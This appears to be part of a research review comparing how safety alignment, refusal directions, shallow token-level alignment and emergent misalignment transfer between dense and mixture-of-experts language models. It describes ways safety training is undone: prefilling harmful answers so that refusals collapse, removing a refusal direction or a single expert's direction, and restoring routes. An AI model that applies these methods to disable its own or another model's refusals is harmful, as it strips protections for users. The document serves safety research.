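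Three automatic judges rated the MoE models about as safe as the dense ones, and the MoE advantage was clearest in the smallest pair. When Chen and colleagues added 500 refusal examples to the training data, harmfulness fell more in the MoE models. MoE models may learn refusals more easily, but the models weren't matched closely enough to rule out other explanations. The MoE models had more total parameters, and LLaMA-MoE was built from LLaMA-2 7B, a different starting point from OpenLLaMA's. Every model also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

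Chen and colleagues also tested whether freezing the router matters, though they measured accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, not safety. Switch-base, an encoder-decoder MoE model, scored 88.72 with a trainable router and 88.67 with a frozen one. MoLM-350M scored 84.82 with a trainable router and 84.70 with a frozen one. These differences are too small to favour either choice.

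*PsychoSafe* (2026) provides a newer comparison between much more closely related models. It uses supervised training to teach the dense Qwen3.5-27B and the MoE model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to refuse in a psychologically informed way. The generation and judging settings were identical for both models.

Before this training, the dense and MoE models complied with harmful requests at similar rates under each of three prompts. Averaged over many reworded versions of the requests, the rates were 25.4%, 25.4% and 19.0% for the dense model and 26.9%, 26.6% and 17.7% for the MoE model. After training, the MoE model complied in 25 of 22,971 tests and the dense model in 9.

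The training did less well on XSTest, again for both architectures. The trained models refused fewer harmless prompts than the originals but also handled fewer of the unsafe ones safely. Under one prompt, the MoE model responded safely to 41.0% of the unsafe requests, down from 67.0% before training, and the dense model responded safely to 26.5% after training. Both models changed in the same direction, but the size of the change could still depend on architecture or on other differences between them.

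This comparison makes it less likely that MoE models are generally much harder to train to refuse. But it shows little about how the training works inside them, because training could produce the same refusal by rerouting the request to other experts or by correcting the expert that handles it. The researchers used supervised training rather than DPO, which could still affect the two models differently.

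Safety rankings of released models are weaker evidence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared models from thirteen families, and the three safest were all MoE models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. But all three were also reasoning models, and the developers had used different data and safety training. A dense model, Gemma 3 27B, was in the top five. Newer Qwen models were also much safer than older ones, which the researchers think may reflect more effort on safety training.

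## Can a safety conclusion be carried from one architecture to another?

Broad findings about behaviour often carry over from dense to MoE models, but effect sizes, internal locations and training settings carry over much less reliably. For example, both dense models and the MoE model gpt-oss refuse few harmful requests once a harmful answer has started. But when researchers intervened on a single expert in the layer where they could best suppress refusals, this weakened refusals in gpt-oss and had no effect in Mixtral, another MoE model. There is almost no evidence for encoder-decoder models, because none of the replications of these findings included one.

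### Four kinds of conclusion

How well a conclusion carries over depends on what kind of claim it is:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the two models have to share |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Training favours lists because the reward model does | The reward, the reference distribution, $\beta$, and enough training to get near the optimum |
| Training dynamics | Misalignment appears only after the model has learned its task | Similar side effects from each update, and no extra source of sudden change |
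| Location | Refusal depends on one direction in a layer's output | A corresponding part that does the same job |
| Recipe | These DPO settings are safe | Everything that the settings interact with |

The case for transfer is strongest for claims about the objective, because the optimum of the KL-regularised objective doesn't depend on the architecture. Suppose a reward model gives every answer with a list an extra 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimum then multiplies the odds of a list by $e^2\approx7.4$ in any model. If the reference model writes lists in 8% of its answers, the optimal policy does so in 39%, and if the reference model does so in 30%, the optimal policy does so in 76%. The bias towards lists therefore carries over, but how much it raises their frequency depends on how often the reference model already writes them.

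Fine-tuning recipes are the hardest to transfer between architectures. A DPO recipe that had not lowered a dense model's accuracy did lower Instella-MoE's, until Liu and colleagues switched off load balancing. No experiment on the dense model could have revealed this problem, because dense models don't use load balancing.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called *emergent misalignment*. About 20% of its answers to eight questions chosen after the fact were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's architecture, so we can't tell whether this result came from a dense or an MoE model.

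The broadest replication comes from Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The effect is the difference in score between the two versions, which removes any damage that fine-tuning on code does in general. The table shows the five models with a statistically significant effect in at least one of two training runs:

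| Model | Type | Total parameters | Effect, run 1 | Effect, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MoE | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | MoE | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | MoE | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect in both runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture, since the effect grew with the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.67). But every open model they tested above 70 billion parameters was a mixture-of-experts model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

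The correlation also depends on counting all of an MoE model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, both fewer than Llama-3.1-70B's 70 billion. Llama's average effect, 1.5, was larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.1, even though Llama has less than a third of the total parameters.

The training data made a bigger difference than size or architecture. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly more misaligned. Part of this result is less surprising because the test sentences also covered harm and safety. Dense models can be strongly affected too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

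The timing of misalignment carries over only loosely from one architecture to another. With insecure code, both dense and MoE models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. The last safe checkpoint came at step 8 of 40 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 and at step 28 in Llama-3.1-70B. In Qwen3-235B it came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so a safe stopping point doesn't carry over even between two runs of the same model. With the medical data, misalignment appeared much earlier, on average 39% of the way through.

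A more direct comparison of dense and MoE models concerns a related problem. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned four dense models and four MoE counterparts on maths problems, then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. One dataset was GSM8K, with ordinary worked solutions. Another had longer solutions that Yan and colleagues had edited to include lazy reasoning, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points:

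| Dense / MoE pair | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, MoE | Lazy reasoning, dense | Lazy reasoning, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.70 | −0.05 | +22.17 | +21.07 |
| Phi-3.5-mini / Phi-3.5-MoE | +5.75 | +0.67 | +21.27 | +5.73 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral-8x7B | +11.28 | +14.18 | +7.66 | +36.00 |
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | +0.29 | −0.42 | +0.29 | +4.63 |

Yan and colleagues conclude from GSM8K, the ordinary maths data, that MoE models are less vulnerable. The average increase there was 6.5 points for the dense models and 3.6 for the MoE models. But on the lazy reasoning data, the MoE average was about four points higher than the dense one. Mixtral accounts for this reversal. Without the Mistral pair, the average increase would be 14.6 points for the dense models and 10.5 for the MoE models. The models in each pair also differ in total size and sometimes in earlier training, so we can't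 tell from four pairs whether routing protects a model.

Even closely matched models are hard to compare fairly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and tested eight dense models on it. They left out MoE models because LoRA modules on experts aren't comparable with those on a dense layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so a module on one expert would be trained on only about 6% of the tokens if the load were even. With the same LoRA settings, it would therefore get much less training than a module in a dense model.

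Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently, for instance in how often they deceived or discriminated. A dense model and an MoE model could therefore both have a 20% misalignment rate but misbehave in different ways.

### Alignment in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An aligned model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal and continues from there, but if the answer has already begun differently, the model tends to continue that answer instead. The experiments used Llama-2 and Gemma, which are both dense models.

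The finding carries over to at least one MoE family, gpt-oss. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss and other models by having them continue harmful answers that had already been started. With 25 tokens already written, refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that makes no assumption about whether layers are dense or MoE. Given the first few words of a refusal, even a model without safety training can predict the rest fairly well, so later tokens contribute less to training. Each step on an SFT loss raises a token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.90 for an opening token with a probability of 0.10, and 0.02 for a later token with a probability of 0.98. The DPO gradient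 contains the same factor.

Their formal result says that if the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then

$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big\rVert< C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a limit on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is $0.14\,C$. But in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. That makes the bound equal to $C$, which is uninformative, since the softmax alone already limits the gradient to $C/2$. The theory explains why later tokens get a weaker signal, but not why alignment should nearly vanish there.

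In an MoE model, the gradient also leaves out the effect of switching a token to another expert. An update aimed at the opening tokens could therefore change later ones by sending them to different experts. The gpt-oss result suggests that this rerouting doesn't extend alignment much further past the opening tokens, though nobody seems to have measured the effect at each token position.

The depth of safety alignment also depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the dense Gemma 2 9B trained to refuse partway through an answer. When 500 tokens of a harmful answer were already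 written, it refused 58% of requests on one test, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary version. Shallow alignment is therefore a common result of current training, not a fixed property of any architecture.

An encoder-decoder model also writes its answer from left to right, so the explanation should apply to it too. But it might recover more easily partway through an answer, because every decoder layer keeps reading the encoder's representation of the request. This would be simple to test on an instruction-tuned T5Gemma model.

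### A single direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that dense models represent the decision to refuse as a single direction in their internal state. They computed this direction by taking the difference between a layer's average output on harmful requests and its average output on harmless ones. When they removed the direction from a model's internal state, the model complied with more than 75% of harmful requests.

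Marbut and colleagues repeated the test on three MoE models. They also derived directions from the output of individual experts, to see whether one expert could account for the effect. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with when it had no system prompt. The last two columns use a single expert, first from the same layer as the layer-wide direction and then from any layer:

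| Model | Unmodified | Layer's direction removed | One expert's direction removed, same layer | One expert's direction removed, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 | 94 | 65 | 73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46 | 92 | 45 | 88 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 90 | 87 | 91 |

Removing the layer's direction weakened refusals in all three models. Compliance rose by 84 points in gpt-oss but only 26 in OLMoE, which already complied with most requests.

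Marbut and colleagues report how much of the layer-wide effect each expert "recovers", but they divide the compliance rate for the single-expert intervention by the rate for the layer-wide one without subtracting the unmodified model's rate. By that measure, an intervention that did nothing would score 71% in OLMoE and 50% in Mixtral, so Mixtral's 49% for a single expert in the same layer means no effect. In gpt-oss, the same kind of intervention produced about two thirds of the layer-wide increase in compliance. However, one expert was enough to weaken refusals in Mixtral too when it could be chosen from any layer.

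The claim about the output of a whole layer carried over from dense to MoE models. Among the MoE models, the claim that one expert can be enough also carried over, but the expert's location didn't. The layer with the most effective direction contained such an expert in gpt-oss but apparently not in Mixtral. A plausible reason the layer-wide result carried over is that, in both architectures, a layer's output collects everything the layers have computed so far, including the results of attention. With a longer safety prompt in gpt-oss, the layer's direction still worked, but the expert from the same layer had little effect. Part of the refusal signal must then lie outside that expert, perhaps in attention, which dense and MoE models share.

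Later work has weakened the original claim that refusal has only one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, summarises experiments that found families of directions, and others that separated recognising harm from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal, though steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The finding that changing one direction is enough to weaken refusal has carried over to MoE models, but it doesn't show that refusal has only one direction in any of these models.

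In an encoder-decoder model, the direction could be in the encoder's output, the decoder, or both, and a result from a single-stack model isn't enough to predict which.

### Two MoE models with the same experts

Moonlight-16B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have almost identical specifications. Each sends a token to 6 of 64 routed experts and 2 shared ones, and the experts are the same size. But Moonlight scores experts with a sigmoid function and balances the load across them by bias adjustment, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite scores experts with a softmax and picks those with the highest scores.

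Lee and colleagues measured how unevenly each model uses its experts by adding up the differences between each expert's share and an equal share:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64}\Big|\,p_i-\tfrac{1}{64}\Big|$$

On maths text, about 27% of the load in Moonlight would have to move between experts to make it even, compared with about 7% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Matching the distribution of load on maths to that on code would require moving 19% in Moonlight and 4% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Moonlight therefore uses noticeably different experts for different subjects, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite barely does.

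When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on maths, some conclusions held and others didn't. RPB, their soft anchor, nudges the router towards its original choices, while the hard constraint forces every token of an answer to use the same experts. Each column averages a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column:

| Training method | Moonlight | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
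| No anchor | 20.3 | 14.2 |
| Load-balancing loss | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| RPB | 28.3 | 16.1 |
| Hard constraint | 24.1 | 9.4 |

RPB performed best in both models, but its lead over using no anchor fell from eight points to two. The hard constraint did better than no anchor in Moonlight but much worse in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A researcher who tested only Moonlight might have concluded that even rigid control of routing helps.

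DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight also differ in tests closer to safety and stability. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found in their experiments that running fewer experts made DeepSeek-V2-Lite less safe and Moonlight safer. Ma and colleagues found a much larger mismatch between engines in DeepSeek-V2-Lite than in Moonlight.

Nobody has trained the same model with both scoring functions, so we can't tell whether the scoring function caused the difference. The two models also had different pretraining, and Lee and colleagues offer the router only as a possible explanation. A router can strongly favour particular experts for each token and still spread the tokens evenly across all experts, so even use overall doesn't show that its scores for individual tokens are close together.

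Marbut and colleagues measured routing in gpt-oss at closer to the level of individual tokens. The four selected experts held only 15% of the router's probability on average, compared with 12.5% if all 32 experts had been equal. The highest-ranked expert had just 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Because the probabilities are so close together, small changes in the router's scores could easily change which experts are selected. This makes gpt-oss a poor guide to how stable routing is in a model whose router gives its selected experts a much larger share of the probability.

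A report on one MoE model should give the number of experts, the scoring function, the balancing method and some measure of how evenly and decisively the model routes tokens. These details describe the conditions of a result better than the word "MoE" does, and they let readers judge whether their own model is similar.

### Does each architecture need its own evidence?

Some researchers expect behavioural findings to recur across architectures because they think the data and the objective matter most. There is good evidence that the direction of an effect recurs. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned every model that Schreiber and Goldstein tried, and shallow alignment appeared in both dense models and gpt-oss. Models from different families often have similar training data and very similar refusals, which could explain why they share weaknesses.

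The opposing view is that each architecture needs its own evidence, because new parts can fail in new ways. A router can drift, and an MoE model can refuse less often when it runs with fewer experts. Ordinary tests miss some of these failures. Liang and colleagues found that MoE models with near-perfect safety scores lost much of that safety once their original routes were restored.

Models with the same type of architecture can also differ widely, as the three dense models did in Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiments. Testing one dense and one MoE model therefore gives evidence about those two models, not about their architectures in general.

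It is reasonable to use the first view to decide which problems to look for, and the second to decide whether a particular model is safe. Behaviour is usually easy to test in a finished model, so there is little reason to rely on results from another one. Results from other models matter more for things that take a lot of compute to test, such as the settings of a long reinforcement learning run, but claims about these have carried over least well.

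### From a dense 8-billion-parameter model to a large MoE model

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, on harmful requests. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later on. For scale, if one model is certain of a token, a KL of 1.8 means the other gives that token a probability of 17%, and a KL of 0.5 means 61%.

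Suppose a developer wants to know what this implies for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters and a public base version. The result supports a prediction about training dynamics: safety training probably changed the start of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers more than the rest. It doesn't support the same KL values, and it gives no information about which experts are involved. Before relying on the prediction, the developer would need to take five measurements:

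1. **The base model's confidence.** Run refusals through DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and record the probability of each token. If it doesn't rise after the first few tokens, the explanation that Lyu and colleagues give doesn't apply.
2. **KL at each position.** Run the same requests and answers through both versions. In Llama, the early value was 3.6 times the late one. A similar decline would support the prediction, and a flat line would count against it.
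3. **The share that depends on routing.** Run the aligned version with the base version's routes and measure the KL again. Do the same on harmless requests as a control.
4. **Refusals partway through an answer.** KL measures how far predictions moved, not whether they became safer. With 200 requests at each answer length, a refusal rate of 10% would be clearly distinguishable from one of 20%.
5. **The deployed version.** Repeat the refusal test with the software, numerical precision and number of experts that users will actually get.

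If, for example, the KL fell from 2.4 to 0.6 and refusals dropped from 98% to 12% once an answer was under way, the prediction from the dense model would hold. But if restoring the base version's routes also cut the early KL from 2.4 to 1.2 on harmful requests and made little difference on harmless ones, much of the model's safety training would depend on its routing, and later fine-tuning could weaken that training by changing the routes. The developer could not have found this risk by studying Llama, however carefully, because Llama has no routes to change.
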